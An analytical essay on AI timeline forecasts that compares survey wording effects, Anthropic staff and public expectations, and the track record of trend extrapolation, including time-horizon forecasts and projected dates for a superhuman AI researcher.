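The word "every" makes these dates later because they depend on the slowest occupation, just as a summary that uses only the worst score depends on the weakest result. Suppose there were ten such occupations, and a forecaster gave each an independent 93% chance of meeting the standard by 2050. The chance that all ten would meet it by then is 48%. A forecaster can therefore give a median date around 2050 and still expect AI to surpass most professionals much sooner.

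But wording doesn't explain the whole disagreement. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. That milestone is about as demanding as the institute's, so the two groups do expect different things. The institute's panel answered in April and May, before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, but to explain the gap, that one report would have to shift a typical panellist's forecast by about 20 years.

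*The AI expectations gap* (Anthropic, 2026) compares the views of Anthropic staff with those of the American public. In August, the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Better measurements of current models probably wouldn't close this gap, because the groups mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve and how far it still has to go.

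The staff know more about unreleased models and have a stake in the company's success. Respondents may also have had different discoveries in mind. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November would count for someone who meant any discovery as important as Nobel Prize-winning work, but not for someone who meant only discoveries eligible for the prize, since there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

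### How well trends have forecast

The best defence of these methods is that rough trends have often worked. AI Futures Project's best guess is that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone. Its example is forecasting human-level AI by estimating how much computation the human brain performs and predicting when computers will match it. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg did this around 2000 and predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s. Those dates haven't arrived yet, so the predictions look good mainly because many forecasters now expect something similar. Hans Moravec used the same method in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

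Forecasts over shorter periods are easier to score. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as their scenario predicted. They later raised this figure to about 75%. The original figure depends on how they combine the predictions. Averaging over categories gives 58% to 66%, while treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

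The same scenario looks much less accurate on Naam's measure. At 80% reliability, the horizons in *AI 2027* are 111 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 114 times as long as those inside Google. A forecast can be roughly right about benchmarks and revenue but badly wrong about the length of tasks people can hand over to AI at work.

Cotra made a narrower forecast in January 2026. The long-run trend implied that the best time horizon would be a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Recent progress might have been faster, so Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. In March, after METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the January median. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is imperfect, but the trend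 with a modest adjustment was more accurate than Cotra's reaction to one impressive model.

Ho and colleagues also checked what their method would have predicted in September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared. They chose this date because it was about the worst time to extrapolate the old trend. The forecast slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

These are good results for forecasting the same measure about a year ahead. The AI Futures Project's model did worse at forecasting how much AI would speed up AI research. Lifland and colleagues estimated in November, based on METR's assessment of Anthropic, that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by then.

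They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their methods give a range of dates:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
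| Straight-line growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can automate | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The 1.7 is an uncertain starting point because it relies on METR's central estimates of Anthropic's acceleration and of AI's share in it. At the low end of METR's plausible range, AI's contribution would be a speed-up of only about 1.2. The published evidence is mainly the slope of Anthropic's capability index, so a forecast about replacing human researchers depends partly on whether a point on that index represented the same amount of progress in 2026 as in 2024.
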